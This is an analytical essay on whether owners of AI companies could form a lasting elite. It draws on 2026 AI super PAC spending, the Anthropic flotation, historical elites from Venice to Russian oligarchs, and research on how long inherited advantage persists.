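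The economist Paul Krugman thinks AI is more dangerous because wealth was already concentrated before it arrived. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), he imagines AI arriving in 1950s America, which had high taxes on the rich and strong antitrust enforcement, and expects that the country would have contained most of the harm. He argues that wealth is now far more concentrated than in the late nineteenth-century Gilded Age. The share of the richest 1 per cent does not support this, since Kopczuk and Saez put it at close to 40 per cent in the early twentieth century. Krugman probably has a much smaller group in mind, because he writes about the top 0.0002 per cent, a few hundred people.

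### Rich from both work and property

Many of the best-paid Americans are now also among the largest owners of capital, and Anthropic's employees are an extreme case. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), by the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman, contrasts this with the classical picture, in which capitalists live off property and workers live off wages. Milanović calls the overlap *homoploutia*, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". The term covers people who are in the top tenth by all of wages, income from capital and total income.

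About 30 per cent of the top tenth of Americans, or 3 per cent of the population, are in the top tenth for both wages and capital income. If the two were unrelated, only about 1 per cent of people would be, so the American overlap is three times what chance would produce. In Mexico the overlap is below 1 per cent, no more than chance would produce, because rich Mexicans mostly don't work for a wage and well-paid doctors and lawyers don't own enough to count as large capitalists. Milanović and Gilman find the same pattern in Brazil, Peru and Colombia.

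*La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), the Italian edition of the essay, puts the group at 2 to 2.5 per cent of the population in Spain, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. It also reports that 60 per cent of households in the United States have almost no income from capital, compared with 79 per cent in Spain, 93 per cent in Colombia and 96 per cent in Peru.

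Americans in this group still have a salary if the stock market has a bad year, and investments if they lose their jobs. Their average income from capital is about $20,500 per person, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. The top 1 per cent of capital owners get nearly $100,000 per person, or about $400,000 for such a family.

Milanović and Gilman think AI is about to end the arrangement in which the same people have the best jobs and much of the income from capital. If AI replaced lawyers, managers and programmers, families in the 3 per cent would have to live on their investments. Investment income of $80,000 a year implies about $2 million in assets at a return of 4 per cent. Such a family would still be comfortable but could no longer save out of a large salary. Families with hundreds of millions of dollars would hardly notice the loss of their wages. The top of American society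 would then look more like Mexico's, which is divided between owners who don't need to work and professionals who don't own much.

Milanovic had allowed for the opposite in an earlier essay, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*. He imagines a society of four classes: people with no work, service workers who could lose their jobs at any time, the doubly rich, and perhaps thousands of people with extraordinary fortunes. He suggests that the doubly rich might grow in number, because their high incomes let them buy shares in the most profitable industries. Both predictions could hold if the group grew while AI raised share prices and spared its members' jobs, then split once those jobs disappeared. How many families stayed near the top would depend on how long the first stage lasted.

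The Anthropic fortunes belong to that first stage. Most of their owners made them by working for a company that needed scarce skills and paid for them in shares. L Rudolf L argues that this route will close when AI can do such work. The flotation is good evidence that the route was still open in the early 2020s, though only for a few thousand people.

### Prices that anticipate profits

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, including profits many years away. If Anthropic never grew, it would have to earn about $88 billion a year to give investors a 5 per cent return on $1.75 trillion. Investors who pay that price are betting that its profits will eventually be very large. Buyers in the flotation got only about 5 or 6 per cent of the company. The price of those shares is used to value the rest, but the founders and employees could not all sell at that price at once.

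Milanovic argues that AI will probably raise total profits, but that companies may invest so much in it that the profit on each dollar of capital falls. AI could also make older equipment and businesses worthless, which would raise the average profit per dollar again but ruin their owners, including some of today's rich.

A crash would also hurt people who own no AI shares. In the Federal Reserve's November 2026 Financial Stability Report, 87 per cent of surveyed market contacts named AI as a risk, more than named any other. Herbst quotes the report's estimate that the largest American banks have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to large technology companies, data centre developers, utilities and related lenders.

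Most of the new rich would still be well off after a crash. If Anthropic's shares fell 90 per cent from the offer price, about as far as American shares fell between 1929 and 1932, the average employee would have about $3.5 million. That would keep a family comfortable for a long time, but it would not buy much influence over a government.

### What political money bought in 2026

AI companies and their investors have begun to spend some of their wealth on politics. They funded two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. The other,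 Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

The two networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a close race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

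Some accounts of the election make AI money look even less effective than it was. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by 4 November. But the cryptocurrency industry supplied about $170 million of that $250 million, and the AI networks mostly avoided close contests. Only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

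Their successes are equally hard to judge. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, explains that an industry can raise its success rate by funding candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the main crypto network, advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Such donations can still be useful, because a member of Congress who won easily may be grateful or want to avoid a well-funded opponent next time.

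Voters rejected the industry's position on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Democrats won control of Congress the same night, and opposition to data centres helped shape key races, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

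The sums were tiny compared with the fortunes behind them. One per cent of what Anthropic's founders and employees held on 19 November would cover all AI super PAC spending in 2026 about 55 times. The election is therefore good evidence that $79 million can't secure a friendly Congress when voters dislike AI, but it provides little evidence about what several billion could do. Donors may also become harder to identify. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

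Government still has considerable power over AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and President Trump was considering an order that could make the companies share new models with regulators before release.

### Control of companies and competition between them

Founders can keep control of a company even after selling most of it. If their shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, founders with 10 per cent of the shares have about 53 per cent of the votes. Google's parent company and Meta have used this arrangement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose.

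The AI elite has not closed, by the definition used for the earlier cases. Extra votes protect founders from shareholders but not from competitors. OpenAI had the best-known AI product in 2022, yet by late May 2026 investors valued Anthropic more highly. Neither super PAC network has asked for a rule like Venice's ancestry test. Strict safety rules could make it harder for small companies to enter the market, and light rules could let the largest companies use their lead freely, but no law reserves AI for its present owners. The main barrier is the cost of chips and data centres.

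Broad share ownership spreads the gains unevenly. Anyone with a pension or an index fund probably owns a little of Amazon and Google, and through them a little of Anthropic. But if $1 trillion of gains were divided in proportion to current ownership of listed shares, each household in the richest 1 per cent would get about $400,000, and each household in the poorest half about $150.

### Giving, taxes and public stakes

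Some of the people getting rich have called for more redistribution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that people should worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He and the other six founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares. At the first day's closing price, they would give away about $130 billion and keep an average of nearly $5 billion each. The promise doesn't cover the larger holdings of the employees or outside investors. The donors could also keep some influence through the organisations they fund, as with the Rockefeller Foundation.

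Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects the problem to grow even if AI does not cause mass unemployment. Investment in data centres is displacing investment in housing and factories, which need many more workers, so he predicts slower wage growth and a smaller share of income for labour. More income would then go to capital owners, especially the small group at the top that already has political influence. He allows that AI could provoke a political reaction against that group, and the votes on data centres may have been an early sign.

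Politicians have proposed taxes and public ownership. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, said in November that the tax code should stop so much wealth from staying with a few people, Fore reports. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund. The Democrats' new majority could make such plans easier to pass, but Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

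The federal government already owns stakes in around forty companies, including the chipmaker Intel, though Herbst complains that the returns don't visibly reach the public. Even a very large stake in one AI company would not support many people at current prices. All of Anthropic, at its first-day value of $1.75 trillion, would be worth about $5,000 per American, while Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

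## How the timescales compare

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, the owners of the AI fortunes are very rich but do not hold most of the top positions in any country. Earlier groups took between about five years and two centuries to gain most of those positions. An asterisk in the table marks a figure that depends heavily on which events count as the start and end.

| Elite | Source of wealth or power | Formation time | Closure time | How long it lasted | What weakened it |
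|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait's ruling family | Oil | 10–22 years* | Already hereditary | Still in power 80 years after oil exports began | Elected assemblies, and its need for support against Iraq |
| Normans in England | Conquest | 9–20 years | No clear closure | Descendants' advantage halved about every 100 years* | Royal confiscation and slow drift towards the average |
| Venetian merchants | Trade | 170–200 years* | 150–180 years* | 474 years after closure | Napoleon's conquest |
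| British industrialists | Industry | 100–130 years* | Never closed | Until about 1925* | The rise of the professional middle classes |
| Southern planters after 1865 | Land, and terror against Black voters | About 10 years to regain power | 15–30 years | Most Black citizens could not vote until 1965 | Federal voting law |
| American industrialists | Oil, steel, railways and finance | About 40 years | Never closed | Concentration of wealth fell after 1929 | Depression, taxes, unions and war |
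| Russian oligarchs | State assets | About 5 years | No legal closure | Political influence for about 8 years; many fortunes survive | A president who controlled prosecutors and courts |
| AI founders, employees and investors | Shares in AI companies | Incomplete after 4 years | Not closed | Unknown | Unknown |

For Kuwait, the lower figure is counted from the first oil exports and the higher one from the first concession. The Venetian figures are based on merchants coming to power with the Great Council. Counting from 1032 would make formation much faster and closure slower. But under no reasonable choice of dates did elites form as fast in Venice or Britain as in Norman England or post-Soviet Russia.

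### Farming and lasting inequality

The slowest case, and by far the oldest, is farming. It let people store food and own fields, but large and lasting differences in wealth appeared only many centuries after it began.

Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, compared the sizes of 47,019 homes at 1,173 archaeological sites. They calculated a Gini coefficient for each site and dated the site by how many years had passed since farming became common in the area.

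| Years since farming became common nearby | Sites | Average Gini for house size |
|---|---|---|
| Before or without farming | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 | 241 | 0.34 |
| Over 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 |

Most of the rise came after about 1,500 years. Kohler and colleagues connect it with land becoming scarce relative to labour, and with villages becoming part of networks with a large settlement at the top, where some households could profit from trade, taxes or political influence. Small settlements outside such networks stayed at about 0.25 even after they took up farming.

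House sizes probably understate wealth inequality. The mix of regions also changes from row to row, and the last row has no sites from the Americas, so some of the rise may be due to where archaeologists have dug.

*The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* (Bowles and Fochesato, 2024) finds an even longer delay. It uses 185 estimates of inequality in western Eurasia, based on houses, storage areas, land and grave goods, and dates lasting inequality to at least four thousand years after farming began. The difference probably arises because the paper studies one region and counts from the beginning of farming there, not from when it became common in each place.

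Bowles and Fochesato think early farmers had plenty of land but little labour to work it. A household's income depended mostly on strength and skill, which people have in fairly equal amounts and cannot easily leave to their children. The ox-drawn plough let one household farm much more land, so land and animals became the scarce assets. Bowles compares the ox and plough to "a Neolithic robot" in the Santa Fe Institute's *How a 5,000-year-old technology, politics, and culture led to modern wealth inequality*. Early states then protected the new property, and slavery turned labour into something people could own and bequeath. Bowles and Fochesato put the average Gini for wealth at 0.36 where labour was scarce, 0.58 where land was scarce but there was no state, 0.71 in early states and 0.79 in slave states.

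Their model also shows how inheritance affects inequality. Let b again be the fraction of a family's advantage that survives each generation, with wealth on a logarithmic scale. Luck adds new differences in every generation, and in the long run

inequality = (variance of new luck) / (1 − b²)

Surveys of present-day small-scale farming societies put b for material wealth at about 0.48. At that value, long-run inequality is 1.3 times what luck adds in one generation, compared with 5.3 times if b is 0.9. If b were above 1, the gaps would grow without limit. Trammell and Patel expect something close to this under full automation.

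A high b also slows the process. If everyone starts equal, inequality after n generations is a fraction 1 − b²ⁿ of its long-run level. It takes two generations to reach 95 per cent of that level when b is 0.48, but 14 generations, or more than 400 years, when b is 0.9. An AI elite could form faster, because wealth is already very unequal and a single stock market flotation can add more inequality than generations of luck in farming.

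The plough is the most disputed part of this account. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) used the same house-size data as Kohler and colleagues and found no robust change in inequality during the 2,000 years after farming, herding or animal traction became common. It also found no clear break in western Asia around 3500 BC, when ploughing arrived there. House sizes within a settlement can miss differences in land, so this doesn't refute Bowles and Fochesato. But they adjust their figures for people without property, who rarely appear in the records, so part of the jump they find may depend on those adjustments.

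Researchers also disagree about when the first elites appeared. Ruehl (2025), in *When Did Societal Elites Emerge?*, reports the archaeologist Mehmet Özdoğan's view that elites already existed in farming communities on the upper Euphrates and Tigris between 10,500 and 7300 BC. His evidence includes larger houses, elaborate burials and finely made luxury goods. Bowles and Fochesato accept that some early communities were very unequal but argue that this inequality rarely lasted, partly because other people resisted it, sometimes violently.

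By "enduring" inequality, Bowles and Fochesato mean that the gap between rich and poor persisted, not that the same families stayed rich. Even the size of the gap may be a poor measure of power. In *The Origin & Future of Economic Inequality*, a commentary on Bowles's work, DeLong (2026) doubts that inequality has been stable since about 3000 BC. He adds that if all the later changes in technology and government didn't affect the Gini coefficient, it may be the wrong thing to measure. Two equally unequal societies can also differ greatly in how much violence their elites use to keep their position.

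The long delay after farming is therefore a poor guide to AI. Early farmers had no state to enforce large property claims, and for a long time most of them could find more land. AI's owners can already rely on courts, police and company law, institutions that earlier elites took thousands of years to build.

### Florence from 1427 to 2011

Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, tested whether an advantage could last for nearly six centuries. They took the surnames in a 1427 tax survey of Florence, which covered about 10,000 families, and looked for them in the city's 2011 tax records. They found slightly less than half of the 1,900 surnames, and about 52,000 modern taxpayers had one of these matched names.

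People whose ancestors, judged by surname, were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5 per cent more today than people whose ancestors were at the 10th. For wealth, the gap is 12 per cent. Surnames common among lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths in 1427 are more common in the same occupations now.

The elasticity for earnings is 0.04, so a surname that earned 10 per cent more than another in 1427 earns about 0.4 per cent more today. If b had been constant over the 19.5 generations in between, it would have been

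b = 0.04^(1/19.5) ≈ 0.85

This implies a half-life of about 126 years. Elasticities of 0.02 to 0.03 for wealth imply about 104 to 115 years. These figures are close to the estimate of roughly a century for the Normans, although they come from a different country and a different kind of record. A b of 0.4, typical of studies that compare parents directly with their children, would have left less than a ten-millionth of the original advantage.

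Sharing a surname does not prove descent, because an unrelated family with the same name could have moved to Florence later. Barone and Mocetti checked this by assigning the modern surnames at random a million times. Fewer than 1 per cent of these trials produced an elasticity as large as their actual estimate. They cannot fully rule out that families who left or died out differed from those who stayed. They also find mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century than now, so an advantage gained today might fade faster than the average over the whole period suggests.

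The surviving advantage is also small. An extra 5 per cent on these taxpayers' average income of about €24,000 is €1,200 a year. The Florentine families kept a measurable advantage far longer than most elites kept power, but an advantage this small is not enough to govern a city.

### Why some elites formed faster

Conquerors and governments can transfer property that already exists. William needed an army and a list of estates, and Yeltsin's government needed auctions. In both cases one authority decided who got the assets. The new owners did not have to build anything first, which explains how the oligarchs could become rich while the Russian economy shrank.

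People who get rich through markets usually have to create something new and wait for it to outgrow the old fortunes. If the old elite has R times as much wealth as the newcomers, and the newcomers' wealth grows faster by g a year, then

years to catch up = ln(R) / g

On the day of the flotation, Anthropic's founders and employees held about 0.7 per cent as much wealth as the richest 1 per cent of Americans. If their wealth grew 10 percentage points a year faster than that of the richest 1 per cent, with continuous compounding, they would catch up in about 50 years. If it grew 50 points faster, they would catch up in about ten. Everyone with an AI fortune, taken together, would catch up sooner because the group includes people outside Anthropic.

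The stock market can shorten this time further. Venetian merchants had to complete their voyages before they could spend the profits, while Anthropic's employees became rich before the company had earned most of the profits that its share price is based on.

Political positions follow share prices less closely than wealth does. British industrialists were rich for decades before they received many peerages, and most American industrialists never held office. The AI group could therefore catch up in wealth within ten years and still hold few government positions.

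### Whether closure needs control of the state

In the two cases where a group shut others out of politics by law, the group controlled a government. Venice's merchants used the Great Council, and the Southern planters used state legislatures that they had won back partly through terror. Kuwait's ruling family did not need a new law because the throne was already hereditary. America's industrialists bought a good deal of influence, but they never securely controlled Congress and did not shut others out of politics.

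But control of the state was not enough. British landowners held a solid majority in Parliament for most of the nineteenth century and still let manufacturers grow rich. England's kings preferred not to give barons a permanent right to their estates, so that they could still ruin them. A ruler may gain from keeping an elite open, since newcomers who depend on him are often more loyal than old families.

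Bowles similarly says that lasting inequality in the ancient world "required both the change in technology and the state", along with a change in culture. In his view, whether AI makes inequality worse depends on whether rich people can further concentrate their political power and their control of the new technology.

A company can keep competitors out of an industry without controlling the government. Standard Oil dominated American oil refining, but Carnegie could still get rich in steel. An AI company with a large enough lead might enter many industries at once, so a monopoly in one technology could keep newcomers out of much of the economy. The company would still rely on the state to protect its property unless it had its own armed force.

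### What ends an elite

Scheidel (2017), in *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, an extract from *The Great Leveler*, argues that peaceful reform has never reduced inequality as much as mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and plague have. Land reform has mostly worked when accompanied by violence or the threat of it, and economic crises have had only short-lived effects.

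Scheidel's best evidence comes from the Second World War. In VoxEU's *Inequality*, he reports that the richest 1 per cent's share of income fell by nearly a third on average across a dozen countries involved in the war, ranging from 6 per cent in New Zealand to two-thirds in Japan. In France, 92 per cent of the fall between 1938 and the early 1980s had happened by 1945. High wartime taxes, price controls and physical destruction hurt owners of capital, and stronger unions and welfare states later kept inequality low.

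However, Scheidel also writes there that the biggest shock between the wars was the Great Depression in the United States, which reduced inequality without violence, first by itself and then through the New Deal. This is a serious exception to the claim that every large fall in inequality needed one of the four forces. He also reports that inequality fell much faster during the war than afterwards in every country he compared except Sweden.

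Waldenström (2024) raises a more general objection in *Wealth and History*. He finds that wealth in Europe became much more equal over the past century and has stayed that way, mainly because ordinary people acquired more of it. He therefore doubts that lasting equality requires war or progressive taxation. A review from the Independent Institute gives these figures from his book for the growth of wealth between 1910 and 2010.

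| Country | Richest 1% | Poorer 90% |
|---|---|---|
| France | ×3 | ×24 |
| Sweden | ×8 | ×54 |
| United States | ×16 | ×26 |
| United Kingdom | little growth | ×80 |

Swedish fortunes grew eightfold and inequality still fell, so the fall cannot have come only from destroying the wealth of the rich. Scheidel could reply that the world wars and the fear of communism also changed policy in neutral countries. That is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because almost any reform after 1914 could then count as an effect of war.

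Both explanations depend partly on people's work. Plague raised wages because it made workers scarce. Mass armies gave governments a reason to reward soldiers and factory workers. The growth in ordinary people's wealth that Waldenström describes was largely in homes and pensions, which most people paid for from their wages. Under full automation, a plague would not cause a labor shortage, an army might need few soldiers, and people without wages would find it hard to save. Revolution and state collapse could still reduce inequality, unless the elite used machines to prevent them.

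Scheidel's theory is about the size of the gap between rich and poor, but an elite can fall without the gap shrinking. The Normans replaced England's landowners and kept most of the land in few hands, and Russia remained very unequal after Putin subdued the oligarchs. British landowners lost power through elections and acts of Parliament. A country could therefore remove an AI elite from power without a catastrophe, but another elite might replace it.

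### What AI could speed up

Faster growth and higher returns would shorten the time needed to build a fortune or widen a lead, as in the example of the two families with different saving rates. Elections and inheritance would not speed up in the same way. The table shows how much an economy would grow over some of the periods from the earlier cases.

| Period | Length | Growth at 3% a year | Growth at 30% a year |
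|---|---|---|---|
| A US presidential term | 4 years | ×1.1 | ×2.9 |
| From Standard Oil's founding to the Sherman Act | 20 years | ×1.8 | ×190 |
| Venice's closing laws, 1297 to 1323 | 26 years | ×2.2 | ×920 |
| One human generation | 30 years | ×2.4 | ×2,600 |

Growth of 30 per cent a year might not last for decades, but even a few years of it would make most laws outdated. Congress took 20 years to respond to Standard Oil. If it took that long again, it would be regulating a very different economy.

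Governments can move much faster when they want to. Venice set up the Council of Ten within a month of the rising in 1310, and Congress passed most of the New Deal within three years. AI could help officials draft rules and inspect companies, but it would not bring the next election forward. An emergency decree or a coup does not have to wait for one. If machines replaced soldiers and officials, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate, which could shorten the time an elite takes to close itself to newcomers more than economic growth would.

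Inheritance would probably stay slow, because faster growth does not shorten generations, and a half-life of 100 years covers a little more than three of them. Longer lives could lengthen that half-life. Fast growth could still dilute old fortunes, as it did in industrial Britain, and could do so within a few years if newcomers captured much of it. Whether AI makes an elite last longer therefore depends mostly on whether people outside the elite can still get rich.

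### Forecasts of when the outcome becomes fixed

Some writers on AI expect the process to take only a few years. In an early version of his argument about the intelligence curse, Drago predicted that the outcome would become fixed one to five years after the arrival of widely available AI that does most work better and more cheaply than people. He did not calculate this range. He thought such AI was more than 90 per cent likely to exist within 20 years.

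The oligarchs formed in about five years, but their position was not yet secure. No elite in the table both formed and closed that quickly. Drago would presumably reply that these elites all needed workers. That is a fair point about the mechanism, but it gives no particular reason to expect one to five years instead of ten or twenty.

A 2026 simulation gives a more exact date. It puts the end of the period in which society can still intervene at around 2027. The model assumes that AI laboratories gain power as their technology improves and replaces workers, and it sets the crisis point at a 60 per cent share of power. Society's response comes in two steps. The public notices the problem about 1.5 years after unemployment becomes visible, and policy follows about 2.5 years later. Lobbying then weakens whatever laws pass:

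effective response = strength of policy × (1 − share captured by the laboratories)

If policy is at half its possible strength and the laboratories capture 90 per cent of it, the effective response is 5 per cent. In the simulation, the response is below 8 per cent at the crisis point in every scenario.

The 2027 date depends heavily on when machines replace workers. In the simulation's fastest scenario, the crisis comes around 2031, and the two delays total four years, so the last chance to act is in 2027. The other scenarios put the crisis around 2038 or 2041, so with the same delays the last chance would come around 2034 or 2037.

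The delay for policy is also uncertain. The model uses 2.5 years, but its two examples took longer, with four years for the European Union's data protection law and six for the Sherman Act. With those delays, the same subtraction would put the deadline between 2023 and 2025, which has already passed. The delay for public awareness, however, may be too long. Voters were already rejecting data centres in November 2026, before AI had caused mass unemployment.

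Two other assumptions look weak. The model assumes that a leading laboratory's advantage can grow over time, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in value despite OpenAI's early lead. It also bases political capture on the recent growth of lobbying, including a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's spending in one year. Spending can grow that fast from a low base, but it does not buy influence in proportion, as the AI super PACs found in the midterms. The simulation's creator calls the capture mechanism its least well-supported part and would not be surprised by an error of three to five years. An error of five years either way would put the deadline anywhere between 2022 and 2032.

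The simulation does identify a real danger that people might notice the problem only after losing the economic power to do anything about it. Its creator knew of no case in which a population had checked concentrated power after losing most of that leverage. Kuwait is a partial example, because its rulers conceded an elected assembly after oil had made them much less dependent on the merchants. But that took a threat from Iraq, and the ruling family stayed in power.

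### Few cases, and none without labour

The historical cases share a selection problem because an elite formed or returned to power in every one of them. If 100 groups found a new source of wealth and only seven came to dominate their societies, a historian who studied just those seven could measure how long they took, but not how often such groups failed. Georgia's land lottery of 1832 made some families richer without leaving their descendants better off, and Norway's oil did not produce a ruling family. Such cases are easy to leave out because they give a historian of elites little to describe.

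The number of cases is also very small. Leaving out Kuwait, where the throne was already hereditary, none of the six earlier groups in the table shut others out by law within five years of reaching the top. This would be weak evidence even if the six were a random sample, because if 39 per cent of all elites closed that quickly, a random sample of six would still include none about one time in twenty. The six are not independent either, since American reformers and Russian privatisers both knew what had happened in other countries.

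In every case, the people in power still needed human labour. Norman lords needed peasants, Venetian merchants needed sailors, and planters needed people to grow cotton. Even Kuwait's rulers relied on migrant workers and human soldiers. How quickly those elites rose can serve as a rough guide to how quickly an AI elite could form while people still have jobs. After full automation, the owners would no longer face strikes, labour shortages or soldiers who refuse to fire, and no earlier case shows how long an elite lasts without those constraints.
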